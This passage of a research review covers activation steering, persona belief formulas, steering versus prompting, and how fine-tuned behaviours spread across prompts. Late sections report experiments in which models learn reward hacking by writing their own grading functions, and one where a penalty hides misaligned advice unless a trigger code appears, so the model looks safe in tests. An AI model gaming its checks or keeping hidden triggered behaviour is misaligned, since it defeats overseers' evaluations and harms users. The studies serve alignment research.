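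Ablation at the last layer also works poorly on behaviour spread over a whole text. Dang and Ngo asked for stories in which the main character feels a given emotion and removed the direction for that emotion. At normal strength, this changed the share of stories that a judge labelled with the emotion by an average of 2.9 percentage points. At three times the strength, centred ablation removed 60% of the emotion's vocabulary but lowered the share by only 19 points. It also substantially changed more than half of the replies to unrelated requests. The direction for anger mainly promoted the quotation marks that close shouted dialogue. When Dang and Ngo removed it, the stories expressed the anger in the narration instead.

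These stories don't show that a diffuse mode is impossible to remove. An edit to the last layer affects only the choice of the next token, but removing an emotion in the middle layers could change how the model plans the story.

### How far can steering go?

Adding more of a direction can eventually weaken the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including personality traits, formatting habits, pirates and Marie Curie. For most of them, the score for the target rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, reaching almost zero at the highest strengths. Clarifying questions showed no such peak, perhaps because the longest vector tested was about as long as a typical activation.

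The usable range of steering strengths is hard to predict from the examples used to build the vector. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. Using more examples did help with the vegan persona, by making stronger steering usable.

It is less clear which kinds of behaviour are easiest to steer. In one of Bas and Novak's analyses, formatting habits and characters such as pirates reached the highest peaks. In another, personality traits had the highest average score, at 90.8 out of 100, compared with 67.1 for characters. Public figures did worst in both, with an average of 51.4, perhaps because a vector can convey Marie Curie's manner without supplying the facts of her life. Bas and Novak applied all the vectors at layer 15, and other layers might have suited some targets better, as they did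 for the behavioural mode axes.

Control also depends on how specific the target is, and simple difference-of-means vectors are much better at setting a general manner than at producing an exact word. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided each target into three levels. For example, they steered a model to express autonomy, then to do so by stressing its own choices, and finally to use the word "self-authored". In Gemma 2 9B, difference-of-means vectors for personality scored 3.10 out of 4 at each of the first two levels but only 0.05 at the third, about the same as no steering. Vectors trained specifically for steering reached 2.12 at the third level, so the failure is partly due to how researchers build the vector.

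### What does control cost?

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, asked how much control is available if a model may lose only a little of its general ability. The experiment covered seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and a wish for self-preservation, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down gave 56 cases. For every case, Raj chose the layer with the strongest control and then the strength with the largest effect, subject to this condition on three tests of knowledge and reasoning:

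lower confidence limit of the change in accuracy ≥ −budget

The allowed loss of accuracy was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then kept these settings unchanged and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if steering still had a clear effect on the behaviour and the loss of accuracy stayed within the limit.

| Budget | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that held up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
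| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from not showing that ability was intact. Some of these may be due to noise. Suppose steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The lower confidence limit on the change in accuracy will be about 1 point below zero, even though accuracy is the same. The rise from 37.5% to 72.7% may therefore partly reflect the size of the tests.

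Settings that stayed within the 3-point budget on three tests still lowered accuracy on school mathematics by an average of 10.2 points. However, each case used only 64 questions, and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Dang and Ngo found a similar gap between multiple-choice tests and ordinary replies. Their edits changed MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points but substantially rewrote up to 88% of replies to harmless requests, although most of the rewritten replies were no worse.

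Control over multiple-choice answers does not always carry over to free text either. On a scale from 0 to 4, Raj's judge rated sycophancy at 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, which looks more like general disturbance than control.

Steering one behaviour can also change others. Raj measured 1,176 such side effects and compared them with the cosine similarity of the two behaviours' vectors. Cosine similarity weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would increase or decrease (a correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted the size of the change (0.04). Side effects were largest about 42% of the way through the network, close to where steering worked best in three of the four models. Choosing a layer only for its control over the target behaviour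 may therefore make side effects worse.

In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range of side effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used five steering methods to change harmful content, hallucination and bias, then measured other behaviours such as sycophancy, moral judgement and political views. How well the steering worked and how large its side effects were depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour. A method that works with few side effects in one model therefore needs to be tested again in another.

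Changing only the tokens that need correcting can reduce the damage, as in the two boundary rules that Herbster and colleagues tested. Both rules also worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than adding a vector to every token. But the rule that moves activations to a fixed target lowered Llama's general abilities when it was used to steer for honesty. Activations from neutral prompts lay near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the rule changed them too. As with ablation, researchers need to know where ordinary activations lie as well as which direction to use.

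Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction also worked in a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with emergent misalignment, although they had extracted the direction from the original model. Training on risky financial advice had lowered the model's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with reflection. Both scores are above the original model's, so steering did more than undo the harmful training. This is useful for control, but we learn little from it about what the training had changed.

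### Is the effect specific to the direction?

When a steering vector changes a behaviour, the cause may be the concept in its label, a related concept or the disturbance itself. The usual check is to compare it with random vectors of the same length, but this is not quite fair. A model can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so vectors of the same length can have very different effects.

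In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead matched vectors by how much they disturb the model. They measured the disturbance on neutral prompts as a KL divergence, which compares next-token probabilities with and without steering. They then scaled every vector to produce nearly the same KL divergence, without looking at the vectors' effects on the behaviour under study.

Their main test compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 control directions, 320 of each of three kinds. The first kind was completely random. The second kind consisted of random combinations of the eight main directions along which the activations vary. For the third kind, they took the pairs of examples behind the original vector, swapped the two members of each pair at random and averaged the differences as usual.

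The original vector raised the score for resisting the user's false claim by 4.23. The completely random vectors raised it by an average of 1.12, or 26.5% as much. If the effect depended only on direction, the increases and decreases from random vectors should roughly cancel out, leaving an average near zero. The positive average suggests that disturbing this model in almost any direction reduces its measured sycophancy somewhat.

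Raj also compared steering vectors with controls of matched KL divergence, and the controls' average effect was close to zero. The two results are compatible because Raj steered every behaviour both up and down and counted a change in the intended direction as a gain. A disturbance that always raises a score would count as a gain when steering up and a loss when steering down, so its effects would largely cancel out in the average.

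In *SteerCheck*, none of the completely random directions or those built from the main directions of variation matched the original vector's average effect. Four of the 320 directions built from swapped pairs did, which was just enough for the vector to fail the strict standard that Luo and colleagues had set beforehand. The vector also had to beat the controls on the test items where steering worked worst, but it failed against all three kinds. The researchers don't know how sensitive this part of the test is, so this second failure is only weak evidence that the vector lacks a specific effect.

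The directions built from swapped pairs are a harder comparison than they seem. If the difference between the two members were exactly the same in every pair, swapping some pairs would make the average shorter or reverse it, but after rescaling it would still lie along the original line. With dᵢ as the difference for pair i and v as the original unit vector, the typical spread of the cosine similarities is approximately:

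A = typical size of ⟨dᵢ, v⟩ / typical length of dᵢ

In this case A was 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for the completely random directions. Adding more pairs doesn't make A smaller. A quarter of the directions from swapped pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original vector, and the four that outperformed it were all close to it, with similarities of 0.80 to 0.93.

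The effect of steering also grew quickly with similarity and then levelled off. Control directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the original vector had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. Direction clearly matters, since reversing the original vector changed the score by −3.90. But many other directions would have worked nearly as well, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses this particular vector.

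To check how the vector changed the model's behaviour, Luo and colleagues also wrote prompts about 64 facts in which the user was either wrong or right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways, which gave four comparisons. In all four, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, so testing only those prompts would have made it look successful. But in three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as expected if the vector made the model contradict people rather than stick to the facts.

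The same two vectors gave different results when the models answered in free text. Human raters found that steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without a clear loss when the user was right. Qwen3-14B showed no clear improvement, although the only earlier comparison without a loss had been in Qwen. An automatic judge might not have given a reliable verdict, because the one that Luo and colleagues tried did not agree closely enough with the human ratings.

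The full test is hard to pass, but a vector for continuing English text in French passed every part of it in both Qwen and DeepSeek.

### What does a sound claim need?

To claim that a signal predicts a mode, researchers need to test it on new examples and against a baseline that uses only the prompt, such as Jalal-Kamali's small model. To claim that they can control the mode with it, they also need to fix the layer and strength before they see the final test results. Luo and colleagues recommend choosing the strength on neutral prompts, so that no one can tune it to produce the desired effect. They also recommend using comparison directions that disturb the model as much as the vector under test, and reporting how similar those directions are to it.

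The test cases should include some where the intended concept and its likely substitutes call for different answers. Tests of arithmetic did this by including correct minus signs, and tests of sycophancy did it by including users who were right. Researchers should also steer in both directions, read free text as well as multiple-choice answers, and measure skills that weren't used to choose the steering strength. Automatic judges are especially unreliable on broken replies. Two automatic safety judges used by Dang and Ngo largely agreed on fluent text, but on 120 degenerate replies from Gemma 2 9B, one labelled 1.7% harmful and the other 98.3%.

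Researchers need separate evidence to claim that control is impossible. Luo and colleagues advise first testing directions whose similarity to a working vector is known, to find out how large an effect the experiment could detect. If removing one direction fails, researchers should also try removing several together and at more layers, because the model may have more than one way to produce the behaviour.

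The clarifying-question study meets many of these standards. It used new requests, included a baseline for the probe, steered in both directions, and compared removing the direction with removing a random one. It did not use control vectors matched for how much they disturb the model, or measure the model's other abilities. All of its requests were slightly awkward, so it isn't clear whether the direction represents asking for clarification or something related, such as reluctance to write an unkind message. Another test could use friendly requests with essential details missing. If removing the direction also stopped the model from asking for those details, reluctance would be a much less likely explanation.

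## Do prompts and steering vectors set the mode in the same way?

A developer can make a model answer like a narcissist either by putting examples of narcissistic answers in the prompt or by adding a steering vector to its activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that both methods change the probability that the model assigns to a persona, which they call the model's belief in the persona.

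### Examples as evidence

The account updates odds with Bayes' rule, as the persona selection model does for training examples. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. Each example in the prompt counts as evidence for the persona, and steering changes the odds the model starts with:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log o))

Here o is the odds on the persona, p is the probability of an answer that fits it, N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constant b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, so it is negative for a persona that the model rarely expresses. One unit of steering shifts the log-odds by a, and γ sets how much the examples count. The number α, which is between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less and isn't the steering strength here.

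Suppose a = 4, b = −8, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, so that N^(1−α) is the square root of N. With 9 examples and no steering, the log-odds are −8 + 2 × 3 = −2, and the model gives the persona's answer 12% of the time. With 25 examples they are −8 + 2 × 5 = 2, and the rate is 88%. Keeping the 9 examples and adding one unit of steering also gives 2, so it has the same effect as 16 more examples. The model tips from one mode to the other where the log-odds are zero:

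N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

That happens at 16 examples without steering, at 4 with m = 1 and at 36 with m = −1.

Far from this boundary, the same steering changes the rate much less. With a single example, one unit of steering raises the rate from 0.2% to 12%, and with 49 examples the rate is already 99.8% before steering. The switch looks sudden because probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, which change smoothly throughout, so it doesn't require a barrier between the two modes.

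In the formula, steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount, a·m, however many examples the prompt contains. A fixed piece of extra evidence would add the same term, so the formula also can't show whether steering changes the starting odds or adds evidence. Bigelow and colleagues derive the constant shift by assuming that the model detects a persona in its activations much as a linear probe would. Under that assumption, adding m times the persona's direction changes the result by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the activation.

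### How well does the formula predict the switch?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would make a given statement, such as that it will do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Before this question, the prompt included up to 128 others with answers that fitted the persona. They measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", each of which fitted the persona for half of the statements.

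They fitted the four constants to average probabilities at some steering strengths and predicted the averages at others. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98, and the predicted tipping points correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, although the correlation for tipping points in Qwen was lower, at 0.91. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few examples to switch, and the formula still predicted its behaviour well (0.98). The formula predicted less well for traits that models already express, such as an interest in science (0.87).

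The fit is good, but the test was fairly easy. The formula had already been fitted to the same persona at other strengths, so it mostly had to interpolate on a smooth surface. It also described averages over many statements. If the answer to each statement switches at a different number of examples, the average will change more gradually than any single answer. The behaviour tested, a one-word answer to a question in the same format as the examples, is also much narrower than a persona kept up across tasks.

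Jalal-Kamali's data on clarifying questions allow a rough check, in free text, of whether steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to its strength. If it does, equal steps in strength should have equal effects. Going from −6 to 0 raised the share of replies with clarifying questions from 4% to 40%, an increase of 2.8 in log-odds. Going from 0 to +6 raised it from 40% to 60%, an increase of only 0.8. The effect therefore seems uneven, although the 4% is just two replies out of 50.

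Strong steering also broke the pattern in the persona tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held for strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. Beyond those ranges, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. A model whose answers didn't depend on the statement would also score 0.5, so strong steering had probably impaired the model rather than left it undecided. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

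Prompts and steering can also interact in a way that isn't additive. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applied one steering direction under two personas. With a prompt for an evil character, steering raised a judge's rating of evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default assistant, the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. An additive shift could still be present but too small to see so far from the boundary. However, the same steering led the default assistant to comply with 45% of harmful requests, so it clearly had some effect. The paper's explanation is that the direction amplifies whichever persona is active, an effect the belief formula doesn't include.

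### Similar behaviour, different activations

A prompt and a steering vector can produce the same behaviour while putting the network in different states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly. The argument does not show whether some prompt could come close.

Prompts and steering vectors can have the same effect on an attention head, which outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that, under certain conditions, steering one existing token can change a head's output exactly as adding a prompt token would. Suppose the existing token has weight 1 and value (2, 0), and the added token would have weight 3 and value (0, 4). Together, they would have a weighted sum of (2, 12) and a total weight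 of 4. Steering the existing token to weight 4 and value (0.5, 3) gives the same sum and total weight, so the head's output is the same.

The proof covers one layer and assumes the rest of the context stays fixed. The match is exact only for certain later tokens, because each token weights the context differently. In OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow as the researchers added more prompt tokens or steered more positions.

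Prompts also change the activations strongly at some tokens in a reply and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured the effect of prompts by running the same replies with and without a prompt asking for a trait and subtracting the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering for sycophancy at a single layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but later layers brought them closer.

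Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a steering method that sets its own strength at each token:

h ← h + α · max(0, ⟨w, h⟩ + c) · z

α is again the overall steering strength, z is the steering vector, and the learned values w and c determine how strongly to apply z at a token with activation h. Training adjusts z, w and c so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones.

### Does prompting still give better control?

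Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting with many steering methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its reply. A judge rated the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2, and the overall score was their harmonic mean:

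score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and any zero rating makes the score zero. The table also shows how well each method detected a concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Control (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
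| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting gave by far the best control on average, although ReFT-r1 came close in one layer of the smaller model. Difference-of-means vectors and probes were among the best detectors but gave poor control. Dang and Ngo found the same mismatch for refusal.

Incidental differences between the examples, such as their topic, are part of the problem. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by taking about 90% of the examples for each concept from one topic. Their simplest vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the topic's direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Their method, CCS, keeps only the parts of the vector along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, and it scored 0.543 with the skewed examples.

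In the full comparison, CCS still trailed prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.78 against 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 against 1.03 in Gemma 2 9B. But it beat prompting on truthfulness, personality traits and emotions in all three models tested. In Llama, it scored 83.1 out of 100 on personality, compared with 75.2 for prompting. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because Xenos and colleagues tuned CCS separately for each concept but used a short generic instruction as the prompt.

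The method that sets its strength token by token outperformed prompting on AxBench when Heyman and Vandeputte applied it at every layer, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 in Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 against 1.075 in Gemma 2 9B. Varying the strength explains only part of this. A constant vector at every layer, trained the same way, already scored 0.783 and 1.053, so most of the improvement over difference-of-means steering came from training the vectors and using all the layers. Both methods learn from replies written under a prompt, so the results show that steering can reproduce and sometimes improve on the effects of prompting, but not that it can work without prompting.

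Steering does less well with formatting instructions, such as writing a fixed number of sections. The best all-layer steering method for this task beat prompting in only one of four models. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of the instructions with this method and 85.7% with prompting. Combining a prompt with a trained single-layer steering method raised the figure to 93.1%, which is consistent with the idea that their effects add.

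Sparse autoencoders have also improved. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features better, which brought the autoencoders' AxBench score close to that of LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original comparison, well below prompting.

Some trained methods have therefore closed the gap, but simple vectors still lag behind on AxBench. AxBench is also an imperfect guide to behavioural modes, because many of its concepts are topics or particular words. The results for personality and emotion are more relevant, and steering does better there.

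### What happens in a long conversation?

A model stores the keys and values that its attention heads compute for each token so that it doesn't have to recalculate the whole conversation for every new one. The keys determine how much attention a token receives, and the values are the information the heads take from it. If a researcher steers the model while it writes, the layers above the steered one store altered keys and values. The steering vector then affects later tokens both directly and through these altered keys and values, which accumulate as the conversation grows.

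This build-up has a limit when only one layer is steered. Information passes upwards through the layers and forwards through the text, so the stored effects can't return directly to the steered layer or those below it. They can affect those layers only through the words the model writes, which become input to the first layer.

Xenos and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B over 20 turns with five concepts, measuring the share of replies that both expressed the concept and were fluent. With difference-of-means steering, this share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. It fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

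CCS and the system prompt failed in different ways. Under CCS, the share of replies expressing the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the losses came from reduced fluency. Under the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but the concept faded. The belief formula could explain the rise under CCS if each reply expressing the concept counts as a further example. But then the replies under the system prompt should also have strengthened the concept, unless the neutral follow-up questions counted as evidence for the model's default behaviour.

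Neither result shows how much of the damage comes from the stored keys and values, because a repetitive reply makes further repetition more likely even without steering. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Diancheng Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening in attention instead, following the contributions a prompt makes there.

Another remedy is to stop steering early. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This often kept much of the control that continuous steering gives and did less damage to general ability. In one case, the model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse, although the steering had already stopped. Early steering could also change whether a model boxed its final answer to a mathematics problem after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the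 effect lasts through the stored activations or through the text the model has written.

### Are modes stable states?

If a brief push can have a lasting effect, a mode may be a stable state that the model tends to stay in. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes this as a hypothesis and says that the evidence hasn't established it. On this view, a model slides easily into a mode but has to cross a barrier to leave. Kelly proposes measuring the difference with a ratio:

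A = R_out / R_in

R_in is the length of the shortest steering vector that moves the model into the mode within a fixed number of tokens, as measured by a probe. R_out is the length needed to move it out again. Kelly sets out what four explanations predict.

| Why a mode persists | Expected ratio | How the model leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Each token simply follows from the context | about 1 | smoothly |
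| Training reinforced the mode | above 1 for modes such as refusal | smoothly |
| The model's own text reinforces the mode | above 1 | gradually |
| The mode is a stable state | above 1 for all kinds of mode | suddenly, past a threshold |

The ratio A is less informative than it looks in the table, because the belief formula can produce both low and high values without a barrier. With a = 4, a model at log-odds of −8 needs a steering strength of 2 to reach the boundary. If it sits at +2 once it is in the mode, it needs only 0.5 to return to the boundary, so A = 0.25. If it sits at +16, it needs 4, so A = 2. In the formula, the ratio depends only on how far the model starts from the boundary in each direction. The formula also produces a sudden change in probability without a barrier, so a jump in the log-odds themselves would be a better sign of one.

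Kelly's best evidence is that models sometimes recover from steering while it is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic and found that Llama 3.3 70B openly corrected itself and started again in 3.8% of cases. Smaller models did so less often. The on-topic text just before the recovery didn't fully explain it, and disabling 26 sparse autoencoder features made repeated attempts 25% less common. This could be a return to a stable state, but it is rare, and an error-detecting mechanism could also produce it.

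Conversations between models also tend to settle into stable patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model's replies ended up in their own region of a space that represents the meaning of text, and this also happened with different random seeds and with neutral roles. Ko and Geiping also cite an Anthropic report that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other drifted into spiritual language in over 90% of conversations.

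But these debates began from the same opening statements, so they show that models differ in where they end up but don't test whether a model returns there after a disturbance. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each moved towards its partner, some much more than others. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that drift levels off over many turns, and that reminders of the goal can lower the level it reaches. A state that shifts with the partner or with a reminder depends heavily on the current context.

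Much of the persistence seems to come from the model's own earlier replies. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced 70% to 90% of errors in multi-turn tasks to mistakes in previous answers. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), rewriting a single earlier reply improved the outcome in 63.7% of selected conversations that had gone wrong, though most of these single rewrites made no difference. Both papers concern task performance rather than modes, but their results fit the change in manner that Ding and colleagues found after coding sessions.

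A mode can therefore depend on what came before without being a stable state in Kelly's sense. Without steering, only the text carries over from one turn to the next, as with persona drift, so how a model reached a mode can matter only if it changed the text. Steering can also leave effects in the stored keys and values that don't appear in the text.

To separate the effect of the text from that of the stored keys and values, researchers could steer a model for a few sentences, stop, and continue from the same text twice. One run would keep the keys and values stored during steering, and the other would recompute them from the text without steering. If the mode fades faster after recomputation, the stored keys and values were helping to sustain it. If it lasts equally long in both runs, the text alone is enough to sustain the mode.

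## Why do some trained behaviours spread to every context while others stay hidden?

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Although a verbal tic is much shallower than a persona, this one appeared in conversations on all sorts of subjects and became more common with later models.

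Most of the goblin mentions came from responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that had creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

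This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not the third of goblin mentions that appeared elsewhere. Only Nerdy responses could earn the reward, yet mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if they doubled from 5% to 10% of responses with the prompt, they might double from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. Adding the same amount to the log-odds in both contexts would produce this pattern, so a single shared change in the model could account for both increases. Some of the model's outputs then became fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. The data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

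OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex not to use them, and published a command for users who want to remove the instruction and bring the words back. The instruction only hides the habit, but the changes to the reward and data should stop later models from learning it. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good but observational, because OpenAI doesn't describe a training run that differed only in the reward.

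### Shared and local personas

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas, which belong to particular prompts. On this account, if developers train a behaviour under a prompt that evokes something close to the default persona, they change the default persona and the behaviour spreads. If the prompt evokes a distant persona, they mostly change that local persona, and the behaviour can stay hidden under other prompts.

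To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of solving the task. They trained each behaviour separately under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 models. Before any training, they combined each prompt with 10,000 web texts and averaged the middle-layer activations at the last input token. A prompt's distance from the default was 1 minus the cosine similarity between its average and the default prompt's. After training, they measured how far each behaviour had stayed with its prompt:

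narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A behaviour that appears in 70% of replies under its training prompt and 10% under others has a narrowness of 60 points.

Behaviours trained further from the default stayed narrower. The correlation averaged 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, which suggests that a few extreme prompts strengthen the relationship.

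Activation patching links how widely a behaviour spreads to the tokens it depends on. A chat prompt ends with an assistant header, a few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn and are the same under every system prompt. In the fine-tuned Qwen models, the researchers replaced one layer's activations with those of the original model, either at the tokens before the user's message or at the header. When a behaviour had spread widely, patching the header tended to remove more of it than patching the system prompt did. The reverse tended to hold for behaviours that had stayed narrow. In a model that had learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the header at layer 16 of 36 lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%. This doesn't show that the header holds a persona, because the header comes last and its activations can also draw on the system prompt and the user's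 message.

The researchers also changed the distance directly. Under a prompt for a playful, nerdy mentor, they trained the model to reproduce its own default replies to 8,000 web texts, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When the model then learned reward hacking under the same prompt, the behaviour spread completely, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. However, a control treatment that hardly changed the distance also reduced the narrowness of sycophancy, from 26.0 to 16.9 points, so extra training of any kind may explain part of the effect.

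Whether a behaviour spreads also depends on the model's earlier training. Models that learned to mention goblins only under other characters' prompts mentioned them in 0.4% of replies elsewhere. When models had first learned the habit under the default prompt, the same later training raised the rate elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%.

The playful mentor's prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, so the two cases can be roughly compared. In the experiment, goblin mentions learned under this prompt mostly stayed confined to it, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. OpenAI's goblin mentions were also far more concentrated in the Nerdy setting than the complaints might suggest. Even a low rate in other settings was enough for people to notice, because 97.5% of responses came from those settings, and reusing the outputs as training data could have raised that rate.

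### Holding the default persona still

If behaviours spread by changing the default persona, developers could limit the spread by keeping that persona as it was. The researchers' regulariser does this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + w × KL(new model ‖ original model) under the default prompt

Here w is the weight of the penalty, and KL is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

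The test used Qwen3-4B, trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model could earn full reward by solving a problem or by hacking, which meant writing its own grading function. The system accepted any such function that ran without an error. The table gives accuracy averaged over four system prompts, and the range of hacking rates across them. None of the prompts instructs the model to hack, and one forbids it.

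| Training | Average accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| With the usual KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| With the persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The usual penalty, which limits change under the training prompt, prevented hacking but also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. With the persona-preserving penalty, accuracy still improved and the model hardly hacked, even under the training prompt. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward an exploit once the model has tried it, and this penalty made such attempts rarer. The results are averages of three runs with one small model, and the differences in accuracy are not much larger than the variation between runs. Some hacking remained when a prompt explained the loophole (7.6%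 with the weakest penalty tested).

Supervised fine-tuning is different because every training example demonstrates the behaviour. In that setting, a similar penalty mostly confined reward hacking to the training prompt instead of preventing it. Without the penalty, Qwen hacked in 69.0% of answers under the training prompt and 69.5% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 74.2% and 10.7%, respectively.

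The penalty can also help hide harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice, with a random code in the system prompt. Adding the penalty cut the rate of misaligned answers from 49.3% to 4.6% when the prompt lacked the code, but the rate stayed at about 61% when the code was present. The model would look much safer in ordinary tests but remain about as harmful to anyone who used the code.

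### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals.

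The usual explanation is that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose that a model chooses between two ways of answering, and gives the one in the training example with probability p. The training pressure on the log-odds of that answer is then:

pressure = 1 − p

If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the pressure towards Spanish is 0.99, but if the inoculation prompt raises that rate to 90%, the pressure falls to 0.1. Preventative steering with persona vectors relies on the same idea.

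Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of an inoculation prompt matters. This is evidence against the possibility that the model just learns to show the behaviour only when it sees the prompt, since any fixed phrase should then work. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a meaningless string did not. They also taught Qwen2.5-7B that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

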